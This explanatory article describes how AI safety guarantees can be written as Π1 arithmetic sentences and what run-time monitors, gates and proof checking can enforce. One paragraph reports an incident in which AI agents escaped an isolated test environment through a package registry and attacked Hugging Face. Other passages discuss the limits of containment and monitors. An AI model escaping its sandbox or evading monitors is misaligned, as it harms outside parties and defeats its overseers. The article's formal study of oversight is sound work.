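# Expressing AI safety guarantees as Π1 arithmetic sentences

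## How is a guarantee about a program written as a sentence of arithmetic?

A safety guarantee is a claim about everything a program could ever do, such as that an AI agent never sends data out of its closed environment, or that a controller never opens a valve while the pump is on. Tests cannot establish such a claim because they cover only finitely many of its infinitely many cases, but a mathematical proof can, once someone has written the claim as a mathematical sentence. Logicians have had a standard way of doing this since the 1930s, when Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing showed how to treat proofs and computations as mathematical objects. They encode programs and their runs as whole numbers, which turns the guarantee into a sentence about whole numbers.

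In the 1940s Stephen Kleene and Andrzej Mostowski independently worked out the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks sentences of arithmetic by how often "for every" and "there exists" alternate at the front. "This program never performs the forbidden action" belongs to one of the lowest ranks, the Π1 ("pi-one") sentences. A set of axioms without contradictions proves no false Π1 sentence, though it may prove false sentences of other forms. So an AI system deciding whether to rely on proofs from a successor (a system it builds, or a later version of itself) may be able to assume less when those proofs concern Π1 guarantees.

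### Programs and runs as numbers

A program is a finite text, and one crude way to make a number of it is to read its characters as digits in a large base. Logicians prefer codes built from a pairing function, which packs two numbers into one in such a way that both can be recovered. Hetzl (2026), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, a set of lecture notes, uses

⟨x, y⟩ = (x + y)(x + y + 1)/2 + y.

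This sends the pair (1, 2) to 8, and every number is the code of exactly one pair. Pairing a number with the code of a pair encodes a triple, and similar methods encode lists of any length. The codes grow quickly. In Hetzl's scheme, a small tree with five labelled nodes has an 84-digit code. The size doesn't matter because nobody needs to compute with such numbers. It is enough that a program can convert an object to its code and back.

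A configuration is the complete state of a machine at one moment, consisting of the contents of its memory and its current position in its instructions. A finite run is a list of configurations, so it can be coded as a number like any other finite list. Hadzilacos (2025), in *The arithmetic hierarchy*, gives the conditions for a number c to code an accepting run of machine M on input x. The first configuration must be the starting one for x, the last must be an accepting one, and each configuration after the first must follow from the previous one by a legal move of M. A program can check these conditions by simulating M for as many steps as c contains. The relation between M, x and c is therefore decidable, which means that a program can determine in finite time whether it holds in any given case.

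The same holds for a forbidden action, meaning whatever event the guarantee is supposed to rule out. Write Bad(p, x, t) for "program p, run on input x, has performed the forbidden action within t steps". To settle a case, run p on x for t steps and look. The program itself may go on forever, but the check does not. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, use this relation under another name and point out that the step bound is what makes it decidable. Without the bound the question would be whether p *ever* performs the action on x, and somebody who simulates p and sees nothing happen never learns when to stop. The guarantee is now

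Safe(p): for every input x and every step count t, not Bad(p, x, t).

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper that must admit or refuse code from an AI assistant. It uses nearly the same sentence, but fixes the input at 0.

Safe(p) is a sentence of arithmetic in the strict sense, although its English version mentions programs and steps. It stands for "for all numbers x, t and c, if c codes the first t steps of p on x, then no step in c is the forbidden action." With a suitable coding of lists, the condition after "for all" can be written in terms of addition, multiplication and comparison of numbers.

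A physical machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so in principle somebody could verify its safety by listing all the states it can reach. For billions of bits that list is far too long to produce, so Kang and Kim idealise the safety of real systems as a claim about unboundedly many cases. Safe(p) is also a claim about a model of the machine, which may differ from the machine itself. Kang and Kim's example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The tests of that environment treated its package registry as a channel for fetching software packages, but the deployed registry could also be made to send requests of its own. A proof of Safe(p) for the model would have been valid, but the agents would still have got out.

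### The levels of the hierarchy

"For every" and "there exists" are quantifiers, written ∀ and ∃. A quantifier is bounded if it ranges only up to a given number, as in "for every y ≤ 100", and otherwise unbounded. A sentence's level in the hierarchy is the number of blocks of unbounded quantifiers in front of a decidable relation D, so D alone is at the bottom. The sentence is labelled Σ ("sigma") if it begins with "there exists" and Π if it begins with "for every".

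| Class | Form | Example for a program p |
|---|---|---|
| Σ1 | ∃a D(a) | On some input, p performs the forbidden action |
| Π1 | ∀a D(a) | Safe(p) |
| Σ2 | ∃a ∀b D(a, b) | p halts on only finitely many inputs |
| Π2 | ∀a ∃b D(a, b) | p halts on every input |
| Π3 | ∀a ∃b ∀c D(a, b, c) | p runs forever on infinitely many inputs |

The last three examples adapt ones from Hadzilacos. The Σ2 example means "there exists a number a such that, for every input larger than a and every step count, p has not halted on that input by that step". Negating a sentence swaps its quantifiers, so the negation of a Π1 sentence is Σ1 and vice versa.

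Safe(p) has two quantifiers in front, one for x and one for t, and three in its unpacked form. It is still Π1, because consecutive quantifiers of the same kind can be combined into one. "For every x and every t" means the same as "for every number u, if u is the code of a pair ⟨x, t⟩, then ...", and x and t are never larger than u, so the search for them is bounded. Quantifiers of different kinds cannot be combined this way, because their order matters. For example, "for every number there exists a larger one" is true, but swapping the quantifiers gives "there exists a number larger than every number", which is false.

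Bounded quantifiers do not raise the level either. Putting one directly in front of a decidable relation gives another decidable relation, because a program can check the cases one by one. A bounded quantifier can also stand in front of an unbounded one, as in "for every request number y ≤ 100 there exists a step z at which p has answered request y". This sentence is equivalent to a Σ1 sentence, although it has the form of a Π2 one. There are only 101 requests, so if each is answered at some step, there is a latest such step, w. The sentence is therefore equivalent to "there exists a w such that, for every y ≤ 100, there is a z ≤ w at which p has answered request y", in which only the quantifier over w is unbounded. Hetzl uses the same argument to prove the general result for every level. Without the bound of 100, the argument fails because infinitely many answering times need not have a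 latest one.

Textbooks differ on what may follow the leading quantifiers. Hetzl allows only formulas whose quantifiers are all bounded, while Hadzilacos allows any decidable relation. The two conventions define the same sets from level 1 upwards, because every decidable relation has both a Σ1 and a Π1 definition in Hetzl's sense, and we can choose the one whose extra quantifier merges with the quantifier next to it.

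### A worked example: the register that never reads 7

Take a program with no input and a single register, a memory cell that holds one number. The register starts at 0 and gains 2 at each step. The forbidden action fires if the register ever reads 7. The guarantee in arithmetical form is:

For every t and every c, if c codes a list of t + 1 numbers in which the first is 0 and each later number is 2 more than the one before, then no number in the list is 7.

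Everything after the first colon concerns the entries of one finite list, so a program can check it for any given t and c, which makes the sentence Π1.

Running the program produces 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on. A million steps without a 7 verify a million instances of the sentence but leave infinitely many unverified. Proving them all by induction requires showing that the claim holds at the start, and that if it holds at one step, it holds at the next. Induction applied directly to "the register does not read 7" fails at the second part, because a register reading 5 would satisfy the claim and then read 7 after the program adds 2. The register never reads 5, but the assumption that it "does not read 7" is too weak to rule that out.

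A stronger property does the job, namely "the register is even". It has the three features by which Kang and Kim define an invariant:

1. It holds at the start, since 0 = 2 · 0.
2. Every step preserves it. If the register reads 2k, then after the step it reads 2k + 2, which is 2(k + 1).
3. It excludes the forbidden action. If k is at most 3 then 2k is at most 6, and if k is at least 4 then 2k is at least 8, so 2k is never 7.

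Items 1 and 2 imply, by induction on the number of steps, that every entry in every list c of the required kind is even. By item 3, no entry is 7. The proof takes only a few lines and covers every step, because item 2 applies to an arbitrary step. Kang and Kim cite verified operating-system kernels and compilers as real software for which people have carried out proofs of this kind. The invariant is much harder to find in those cases, but the logic is the same.

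### Theories, proofs and soundness

The register proof used facts about addition and the principle of induction. The facts and principles a prover may use must be fixed in advance by a theory. A theory here is a set of axioms that contains basic arithmetic, together with rules of inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* adds the requirement that a mechanical procedure can recognise the axioms and the correct uses of the rules. A proof is then a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, and a program can check whether a given sequence proves a given sentence.

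Two theories come up constantly. Robinson arithmetic has a handful of axioms about zero, the successor operation (adding 1), addition and multiplication, and no induction. Peano arithmetic (PA) adds the induction axiom

if φ(0), and if φ(n) implies φ(n + 1) for every n, then φ(n) for every n

once for each formula φ of the language. That makes infinitely many axioms, but recognising one is a routine task. PA is the standard theory of whole numbers, and the register proof goes through in it with "entry n of the list c, if there is one, is even" in the place of φ(n).

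A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including both "p is safe" and "p is not safe", so its proofs are worthless. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true of the whole numbers, and sound for a class of sentences, such as the Π1 sentences, if every theorem in that class is true. A sound theory is consistent, since a sentence and its negation cannot both be true. But a consistent theory may not be sound, and much of the interest of Π1 guarantees is in what can be concluded from consistency alone.

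### What it means to call a guarantee Π1

Calling a guarantee Π1 has to mean more than that it has the same truth value as some Π1 sentence. The register sentence is true, and so is 0 = 0, which has no quantifiers. If having the same truth value makes two sentences equivalent, then every true sentence, however many quantifiers it has, is equivalent to 0 = 0, which is at the bottom of the hierarchy. If levels depended only on truth values, every sentence, true or false, would be at level zero.

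Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true. Its safety sentence is therefore equivalent to either 0 = 0 or 0 = 1, but because nobody knows which, this equivalence doesn't help anyone decide whether to run the program.

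The set of programs that satisfy the guarantee does have a level. A set is Π1 if there is a single decidable relation D such that p is in the set exactly when D(p, a) holds for every a. The set of all p for which Safe(p) is true is Π1. Its formula can't simply be replaced by 0 = 0, because one formula has to give the right answer for every program. The informative level is the lowest one that works, and showing that a set is not at a lower level takes a separate argument. A clumsy formula can easily make the level look too high. For example, Hadzilacos writes the set of pairs of machines that accept the same inputs first as a Π2 set and then, by changing the order of some quantifiers, in a Π3 form.

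The same distinction limits what undecidability results imply. No algorithm can sort all programs into safe and unsafe ones, but, as Kang and Kim stress, this does not rule out proving that a particular program is safe. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) construct an agent that asks a computer to run programs for it, and show that no algorithm can decide which inputs lead the agent to run a dangerous program. Yet for any fixed length N, the question is decidable for inputs shorter than N, because there are finitely many of them and a finite table lists the answers, though no algorithm can produce the right table for every N.

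A single sentence can still have a meaningful level if equivalence means *provable* equivalence in a fixed weak theory, such as Robinson arithmetic plus induction for Σ1 formulas only. This theory is strong enough to justify merging quantifiers at level 1, so Safe(p) counts as Π1 whether it is written with one quantifier or three, but too weak to settle most of the sentences anyone wants to classify. The theory has to be weak because any theory that proves Safe(p) also proves it equivalent to 0 = 0. The level of the set is relevant to how hard a kind of guarantee is to verify, while the form of the sentence proved is relevant to whether to believe a particular theorem.

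### What basic arithmetic proves, and what it does not

Robinson arithmetic, although weak, proves every true Σ1 sentence. For example, if the register had started at 1 instead of 0, it would hold 1, then 3, 5 and 7, and the forbidden action would fire after three steps. The proof lists these values and checks that the list begins with 1, goes up by 2 each time and contains a 7. Each check is a sum of specific numbers, and the axioms for addition are enough to prove it.

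*Σ1 completeness* (Open Logic Project, 2026) gives the general argument, which has the same structure. If "there exists a number a such that D(a)" is true, then D(n) is true for some particular number n. D has only bounded quantifiers, so "for every y < k" expands into k cases joined by "and", and "there exists a y < k" into k cases joined by "or". Only equations and inequalities between particular numbers remain. Robinson arithmetic proves the true ones and refutes the false ones, so it proves D(n), and the existential sentence follows in one step.

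This means that if p ever performs the forbidden action on any input, every theory considered here proves that Safe(p) is false. But if p is safe, the truth of Safe(p) does not by itself provide an invariant or any other proof of Safe(p).

The consistency of a theory T is also a claim of this kind. Whether a number c codes a proof in T of 0 = 1 is decidable, because checking proofs is mechanical. Con(T), the sentence that no number codes such a proof, is therefore Π1. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, if T is consistent and contains elementary arithmetic, then T does not prove Con(T). The usual proofs of the theorem require somewhat more arithmetic than Robinson's axioms provide, and PA has more than enough.

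The theorem depends on writing Con(T) in the natural way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an alternative definition of provability, due to J. Barkley Rosser, which counts a proof of a sentence only if no proof of its negation has a smaller code. For a consistent theory, this definition picks out the same theorems as the usual one, but the theory can prove the "consistency" sentence built from it. The theorem also allows a stronger theory to prove the consistency of T. Standard set theory, for instance, proves Con(PA). If set theory is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency. A still stronger theory could prove that set theory is consistent, but the same question would remain open about the stronger theory.

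## Which guarantees are Π1 sentences?

Safe(p) rules out one forbidden action. People want many other guarantees of this kind, such as that two processes never write to the same file at once, or that an agent sends no messages after reading a private file. Computer scientists call these safety properties. Most safety properties that come up in practice give Π1 sentences, but some do not, because the definition of a safety property does not require that a program can recognise a violation.

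### Safety properties as closed sets

Leslie Lamport introduced the idea in 1977. A safety property, in Lamport's account, is a claim that some "bad thing" does not happen during a run. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run as an infinite sequence of states (if the program stops, its last state repeats forever) and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if all of its runs belong to the set. P is a safety property if

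for every run σ outside P, there is a number i such that every run with the same first i states as σ is also outside P.

Those first i states are a bad prefix, which means the violation has already happened and no continuation can undo it. In the register example, any beginning that contains a 7 is a bad prefix for "the register never reads 7". The claim "the register eventually reads 7" has no bad prefixes, because a register that has not yet read 7 could still do so at the next step. A run without any 7 therefore violates this claim without having a bad prefix, so the claim is not a safety property.

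One of Alpern and Schneider's examples of a safety property is partial correctness, which means that a program never stops with a wrong answer. A program that never stops is also partially correct, because safety properties can forbid things but cannot require that anything happens.

The definition also has a geometrical form. Faran and Kupferman (2016), in *Spanning the Spectrum from Safety to Liveness*, set the distance between two runs at 2⁻ⁱ, where i is the first position at which they differ, so runs are close if they agree for a long time. A set of runs is closed if it contains every run to which its members come arbitrarily close. The safety properties are exactly the closed sets, and the proof is short:

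- Suppose P is a safety property and its members come arbitrarily close to σ. If σ were outside P, it would have a bad prefix of some length i, and no member of P could agree with σ that far. So σ is in P.
- Suppose P is closed and σ is outside it. Then the members of P cannot come arbitrarily close to σ, so for some i none of them shares its first i states. Those states are a bad prefix.

"The request eventually receives an answer" fails this test. The answer may come at step 1 in one run, at step 2 in another, and so on. These runs all have the property, but they come arbitrarily close to the run in which no answer ever comes, which does not have it.

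### Violations that a program can recognise

Every run that violates a safety property has a bad prefix, but the definition doesn't require a way to tell which prefixes are bad. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, proves that all safety properties are monitorable, under a definition of "monitorable" that leaves computability aside. According to *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019), Kim and Viswanathan argued that a safety property must also meet a computability condition to be monitorable.

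A safety property gives a Π1 guarantee if there is a mechanical test that flags only bad prefixes and flags at least one beginning of every violating run. The guarantee is then "for every input x and every step count t, the test does not flag the first t steps of the program p on x".

The test may flag a violation long after it happens. Suppose we only have a procedure that halts on bad prefixes and runs forever on all others. We can turn it into a decidable test by limiting its running time. The test flags the first t steps of a run if the procedure halts within t steps on some prefix of them. If a run goes wrong at step 10 and the procedure takes a million steps to halt, the test flags the run at step one million. The guarantee is still a Π1 sentence because it quantifies over all t, but the flag may come far too late to prevent the damage.

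Two guarantees about an agent that starts other programs show why the condition matters. Launch(p, x, t, q, y) means "at step t, program p, run on input x, launches program q on input y". Like Bad, this relation is decidable.

| Guarantee about p | Quantifier form | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Never launches a program that fails to halt | For all x, t, q, y there exists an s such that, if Launch(p, x, t, q, y), then q has halted on y within s steps | Π2 |
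| Never launches a program that ever performs the forbidden action | For all x, t, q, y, s, if Launch(p, x, t, q, y), then not Bad(q, y, s) | Π1 |

Both are safety properties, because a run violates them at the moment of the launch and nothing later can undo the violation. If the launched program will perform the forbidden action, simulating it for long enough will reveal this, but no amount of simulation will show that a program runs forever.

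No Π1 formula can express the halting guarantee. For any program e, let p_e be the program that only runs e on input 0. Then p_e satisfies the guarantee exactly when e halts on 0. If the guarantee were Π1, there would be a decidable check that fails for some number exactly when e does not halt on 0. We could then run e on 0 while searching for such a number, and one of the two processes would eventually finish and tell us whether e halts. This would solve the halting problem (deciding whether a given program ever stops on a given input), which Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve.

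*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) gives a more extreme case. In its model, the first event of every run records the running program's code. "This program eventually halts" then meets the formal criteria for a safety property, because the code recorded in the first event already determines whether the program will halt, although no algorithm can work this out from the code for every program.

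### Combining guarantees

The conjunction of two Π1 guarantees is also a Π1 guarantee. "Every a passes D, and every b passes E" means the same as "every a passes both D and E", and a program can run both checks. The same holds for infinitely many guarantees if a single program can produce the check for each of them, because "for every i, every a passes Dᵢ" begins with two universal quantifiers, which combine into one. An agent's guarantee can therefore cover the programs it launches, the programs those launch, and so on without limit. Any chain of launches that leads to the forbidden action is finite, so a number can code it, and the guarantee is that no number codes such a chain.

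Joining sentences with "or" also preserves Π1. "Every a passes D, or every b passes E" is equivalent to "for every pair ⟨a, b⟩, a passes D or b passes E". If both halves of the first sentence were false, a counterexample to each half would give a pair that fails the second. Negation turns a Π1 sentence into a Σ1 sentence. Alpern and Schneider note the same pattern for safety properties, which are closed under union and intersection but not complement.

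Assumptions need more care, because "if A then B" contains a negation of A. For example, "if the operating system never crashes, then p never performs the forbidden action" is true if the system crashes at some point or if p is safe. It therefore joins a Σ1 sentence to a Π1 sentence with "or", and the result is in general neither Σ1 nor Π1. A step-by-step version is Π1: "for every x and t, if the system has not crashed within t steps, then p has not performed the forbidden action within t steps". This version is usually what people mean, and it is stricter because it counts a forbidden action before a crash as a violation.

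Safe(p) already covers all inputs, but only inputs that a number can code. An agent that reads messages, sensor data or web pages may receive an endless stream. There are more infinite streams than numbers, so a sentence that begins "for every infinite stream" is not a sentence of arithmetic at all. Fortunately we can replace the streams with their finite beginnings. If a program reads at most one symbol per step, then what it does in its first t steps depends on at most the first t symbols. "On every stream, p never performs the forbidden action" is therefore equivalent to:

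For every t and every string w of t symbols, p has not performed the forbidden action within t steps of reading w.

If p performs the action on some stream at step t, the first t symbols of that stream are a counterexample w. Conversely, if p performs the action on some w, it also does so on any stream that begins with w. A number can code w, so the sentence is Π1. Hamlen and colleagues likewise search for violations by going through finite prefixes, although their programs may have infinite inputs.

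The replacement covers every environment that could supply the symbols, including a human adversary who adapts to the agent's actions, because whatever the adversary does produces some particular stream. It also covers coin flips if we treat their outcomes as part of the input, though a bound on the *probability* of a violation is a different sort of claim. Adding an assumption such as "the user eventually replies" doesn't change which programs count as safe. We can extend any string w to a stream in which the user replies, so a program that is safe on all such streams is safe on all streams.

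### Every Π1 sentence is the safety of some program

Conversely, every Π1 sentence is equivalent to a safety guarantee for some program. For the sentence "every number a passes D", the program ignores its input, tests D on 0, 1, 2 and so on, and performs the forbidden action as soon as a number fails. Each test ends because D is decidable, so the program performs the forbidden action exactly when the sentence is false.

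The Goldbach program follows this recipe. Its check D(n) is "two primes no larger than 2n + 4 add up to 2n + 4", which a program can settle by trying all the pairs. Pérez-Acle ran this program under test limits from 10 to a million steps. It passed every test, and the longest test examined the even numbers up to 2,000,004. A companion program built on the false conjecture that every square is below one million failed at step 1,001. Mathematicians know of no counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the Goldbach program would pass much longer tests as well.

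The same recipe applied to Con(PA) gives a program that goes through all the proofs in PA and performs the forbidden action if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, the program is safe, but by Gödel's second theorem PA does not prove that it is.

PA can represent the steps of such a search program p, so it proves that Safe(p) is equivalent to the Π1 sentence p was built from. A theory at least as strong as PA therefore proves one exactly when it proves the other. If such a theory proved any false Π1 sentence, even one about primes, it would also prove that some unsafe program is safe. So trusting the theory's proofs of safety means trusting its proofs of all Π1 sentences.

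### Why no algorithm sorts safe programs from unsafe ones

If D has a second argument, the recipe also translates whole sets. For any Π1 set S, there is a D such that x is in S exactly when D(x, a) holds for every a. Writing x into the code of the search program gives a program that is safe exactly when x is in S. Logicians call a Π1 set Π1-complete if every Π1 set translates into it in this mechanical way, and Pérez-Acle proves that the set of safe programs is Π1-complete. An algorithm that decided safety would therefore decide every Π1 set, including the set of programs that never halt on input 0. No algorithm decides that set, so no algorithm decides safety.

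*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) made a version of this argument well known in AI safety. It describes a program, HaltHarm, that takes a machine T and an input I, runs T on I in isolation, and then calls a routine that harms humans. The isolated run does no harm itself, so HaltHarm harms humans exactly when T halts on I. An algorithm that could decide which programs harm humans would therefore solve the halting problem.

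An algorithm can list all the unsafe programs by running every program on every input for longer and longer and recording those that take a forbidden action. Pérez-Acle uses a program like HaltHarm to show that no algorithm can list exactly the safe ones. If one could, then for any T and I we could run T on I while waiting for HaltHarm to appear on the list. Either T would halt or HaltHarm would appear, so we would learn whether T halts on I.

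Automated attackers do not get around this. Suppose a model proposes attacks on a program, a checker runs each one, and the procedure labels the program safe after a number of failed attacks computed in advance from its code. Kang and Kim prove that any such procedure passes infinitely many unsafe programs. If it passed only finitely many, adding a table of those exceptions would in principle turn it into a procedure that decides safety, which is impossible. A better model finds more attacks, but its failure to find one still cannot reliably establish safety for all programs.

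These are worst-case results. Pérez-Acle also drew 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6% were unsafe. An 8-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions. A 64-step test missed two unsafe programs in the whole sample, and a 128-step test missed none. Short random programs that misbehave mostly do so early. This is weak evidence about software written for a purpose, and no evidence about a program whose author wants it to pass the test, since the author can delay the misbehavior for any number of steps.

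### What a run-time monitor can enforce

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude from their theorem that containing a superintelligence is impossible. By containment they mean a control strategy that predicts whether a program will do harm and blocks it only if it will. A monitor can avoid this prediction by letting the program run, checking each step, and intervening when the next step would be the forbidden action.

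*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that monitors that see only the steps so far, and respond by stopping the program, can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor must reject a bad run after finitely many steps. It also cannot allow a violation that later steps might correct, because the program might stop before those steps occur.

One of Schneider's examples is the policy "no Send after FileRead". Its monitor starts in the state "no file read", where it accepts every step, and moves to the state "file read" when the program reads a file. In that state it stops the program if a Send is about to happen and accepts every other step. Several monitors can run side by side to enforce the conjunction of their policies. For this policy, somebody has to identify every operation that counts as a Send, and Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send messages,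 some of them well hidden.

Monitors cannot enforce some safety properties. Schneider's example is a limit in seconds on how long a user may wait for a resource. Time keeps passing after a monitor stops the program, so the monitor cannot prevent the violation.

Hamlen and colleagues add a condition due to Viswanathan, that an algorithm must be able to decide whether a *finite* run is acceptable, and prove that the policies meeting all the conditions are exactly the Π1 policies. One half of the proof uses the search through finite prefixes. For the other half, any Π1 policy has a program M that halts exactly when its input is the code of a program that violates the policy. A monitor can read the code of the program it is watching, run M on that code for one more step each time the watched program takes a step, and raise the alarm if M halts. This monitor formally meets every condition, but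 the timing of its alarm is unrelated to when anything bad happens.

For this reason, Hamlen and colleagues treat Π1 as an upper bound on what monitors can enforce. They describe a service that lends a resource to one program at a time and cannot take it back. When a program signals that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another program. The policy is that no program may send this signal if it could still use the resource afterwards. This policy is Π1 because a use after the signal is a recognisable violation. But a monitor that waits for that use is too late, since the second program already has the resource, and a monitor that acts at the signal would have to solve the halting problem. The guarantee "never launches a program that ever performs the forbidden action" has the same difficulty if the launched program runs on a machine the monitor cannot reach.

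Hamlen and colleagues instead propose the class of Π1 policies that program rewriting can also enforce. A rewriter changes each program before it runs, so that the new version always obeys the policy and behaves equivalently to the original if the original already obeyed it. For example, to enforce the policy that a program never writes to a disk's boot sector, the rewriter inserts a check before every step. The check looks one step ahead, for each symbol the program might read, and halts the program if a forbidden write could come next. The rewritten program is safe whatever the original was, and the proof needs to mention only the inserted checks. A simple algorithm can therefore make every program safe, even though no algorithm can tell which programs already are, provided that a check can recognise and block the forbidden action. A check can't do this for "harms humans", so the theorem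 of Alfonseca and colleagues matters more for that policy.

Rewriting can also enforce some policies outside Π1. In an example from Hamlen and colleagues, a program must behave exactly as if a secret file did not exist. The rewriter makes every directory listing omit the file, without having to determine whether the original program would have reacted to it.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies monitors, called gates, for AI agents that send email, move money and call other tools. A gate must decide before each action, because a sent email can't be taken back. Ray asks that a gate never let a violation through and never alter a sequence of actions that complies with the policy. If the policy permits at least one sequence, a computable gate can do both exactly when the policy is a safety property and an algorithm can decide whether any given finite sequence of actions is still acceptable.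 A daily cap on the total transferred to each recipient qualifies, since the gate only has to keep a running sum. "Never email personal data to an unapproved recipient" qualifies only if something correctly decides what counts as personal data. In practice a fallible classifier makes that decision, so a proof about the gate establishes only that it blocks every email the classifier flags.

Ray's condition is stricter than Π1, because a test that flags violations late is enough for a Π1 sentence but not for a gate. No gate can exactly enforce "never launches a program that ever performs the forbidden action", because it would have to decide before each launch whether the new program is safe. A gate can enforce a stricter policy, and Schneider points out that this also enforces the original one, though it blocks some harmless runs. For example, the gate can allow a launch only if the program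 q comes with a proof of Safe(q), which the gate checks mechanically. Engineers already use this arrangement, called proof-carrying code, for ordinary software. The gate will block some safe programs because they lack a proof, and it will let an unsafe one through if the theory behind the proofs can prove a false Π1 sentence.

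## Which guarantees need more than a Π1 sentence?

Guarantees that require something to happen usually need a Σ1 sentence or alternating quantifiers. A specification can be incomplete without one. Suppose two processes share a file and must never write to it at the same time. A program that never lets either process write meets this requirement, although nobody would want it. *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) gives a version of this as the classic example of an incomplete specification. The missing requirement is that a process that asks to write eventually gets its turn.

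### Pressing a button and answering requests

Let p be a program without input, and write Press(p, t) for "p has pressed the button within t steps". The guarantee that p eventually presses the button is

there exists a t such that Press(p, t),

which is a Σ1 sentence. If it is true, running p for long enough proves it. If it is false, p goes on without pressing, and at every step a later press still seems possible. An agent that puts the press off until tomorrow, every day, never reaches a point at which it has broken the guarantee, and neither does a line of successors that each leave the press to the next.

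No Π1 formula can express this guarantee for all programs. A program that runs e on input 0 and presses the button if e halts satisfies the guarantee exactly when e halts on 0. A Π1 formula for the guarantee would therefore make the halting problem decidable. The same argument applies to "never launches a program that fails to halt".

Now let p receive requests numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and write Answer(p, n, t) for "p has answered request n within t steps". The guarantee that p answers every request is the Π2 sentence

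for every n there exists a t such that Answer(p, n, t).

Pérez-Acle calls this guarantee "response". It sets no deadline and no standard for the quality of the answers. Pérez-Acle proves that it is Π2-complete by translating an arbitrary Π2 set S into it. There is a decidable Q such that x is in S exactly when, for every n, there exists an m with Q(x, n, m). Given x, write a program r that handles request n as follows:

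1. It tests Q(x, n, 0), Q(x, n, 1), Q(x, n, 2) and so on. Each test ends because Q is decidable.
2. As soon as a test succeeds, it answers 0.

The program r answers request n exactly when a suitable m exists, so it answers every request exactly when x is in S. For example, if r handles request n by searching for a pair of primes above n that differ by 2, it answers every request exactly when infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2.

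The guarantee that a program answers every request cannot be reworded as a Π1 formula. For any program e, we can write a program that ignores the content of its request, runs e on input 0, and answers when e halts. This program answers every request exactly when e halts on 0, so a Π1 formula for "answers every request" would give a Π1 formula for halting, and none exists. A Σ2 formula is also impossible, because the set of programs that answer every request is Π2-complete and, as *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination* (2015) notes, a Π2-complete set is never Σ2. Pérez-Acle adds that no finite combination of Π1 and Σ1 guarantees, using "and", "or" and "not", picks out these programs. Even a device that answered every halting question correctly could not decide which programs answer every request, although it could decide which programs are safe. Airey, Jackson and Mance (2016) observe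 in *Some complexity results in the theory of normal numbers* that, in general, a completeness result rules out any theorem that would give a simpler description of the set.

For a particular program, it may still be possible to prove a stricter Π1 guarantee, such as one with a deadline, that implies the Π2 guarantee.

Failures to answer are also harder to detect than safety violations. An unsafe program performs the forbidden action at some step, but a request that will never be answered looks the same as one that will be answered later. Pérez-Acle proves that no algorithm can list exactly the programs that leave some request unanswered, and that none can list exactly the programs that answer every request. Both results follow from the fact that no algorithm can list exactly the programs that never halt. Given any program e, a program that waits for e to halt before answering leaves a request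 unanswered exactly when e never halts. A second program handles request n by running e for n steps, then answers if e has not halted and loops forever if it has. This program answers every request exactly when e never halts.

People prove guarantees of this kind for particular programs. Alpern and Schneider (1986) show in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* that such a proof needs both an invariant and a quantity that decreases as the program runs and cannot decrease forever. For a server that handles requests in order of arrival, this quantity can be the number of requests ahead of request n. If the server finishes each request in finitely many steps, this number falls to 0, and the server then answers request n.

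### Stopping for good

Consider the guarantee that from some point on an agent never asks for more resources. With Ask(p, t) for "p asks for more resources at step t", it becomes

there exists an s such that, for every t > s, not Ask(p, t).

"p eventually stops asking for resources" is a Σ2 sentence. It allows any finite number of requests and sets no deadline for the last one. A finite record of p's behaviour can't refute it, because p may never ask again after its latest request, and can't confirm it, because p may ask again even after a year of silence. By contrast, "p never asks for more than 100 units in total" is a Π1 guarantee.

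The Σ2 guarantee is also complete for its level. Let S be a Σ2 set, so x is in S exactly when there is an a such that D(x, a, b) holds for every b. For each x, we can build a program that starts with a = 0 and tests D(x, a, b) for b = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Whenever a test fails, the program requests more resources, moves to the next a, and starts again at b = 0. If x is in S, the program eventually reaches the smallest a that passes every test and stays there, so it makes only finitely many requests. If x is not in S, every a eventually fails a test, so the program makes infinitely many requests.

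The negation, "p asks infinitely often", is therefore Π2-complete. So is any other guarantee that p does something infinitely often, such as reporting to its overseer.

### Keeping the output independent of a secret

Whether a program leaks a secret depends on what an observer can see. In Pérez-Acle's model, the secret is one bit, h, and the program publishes a sequence of values. The observer sees the values and their order, but has no clock and cannot tell whether a program that has stopped publishing has halted or is still computing. The guarantee is that the program publishes the same complete sequence for h = 0 and h = 1.

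Let Pub(p, h, j, a, t) mean "with secret h, p has published the value a at position j within t steps". The two sequences are equal exactly when everything that appears in one also appears in the other:

for every h, j, a and t there exists a u such that, if Pub(p, h, j, a, t), then Pub(p, 1 − h, j, a, u).

The guarantee that a program's published output does not reveal its secret is a Π2 sentence. Pérez-Acle proves completeness by translating into it the guarantee that a program p answers every request. Given p, Pérez-Acle builds a program c that publishes zeros forever if its secret is 0. If the secret is 1, c runs p internally on requests 0, 1, 2 and so on, in order, and publishes one zero after each answer. If p answers every request, c publishes endless zeros with either secret. If n is the first request that p fails to answer, the output for secret 1 stops after n zeros, and an observer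 can in principle learn the secret from the output's length.

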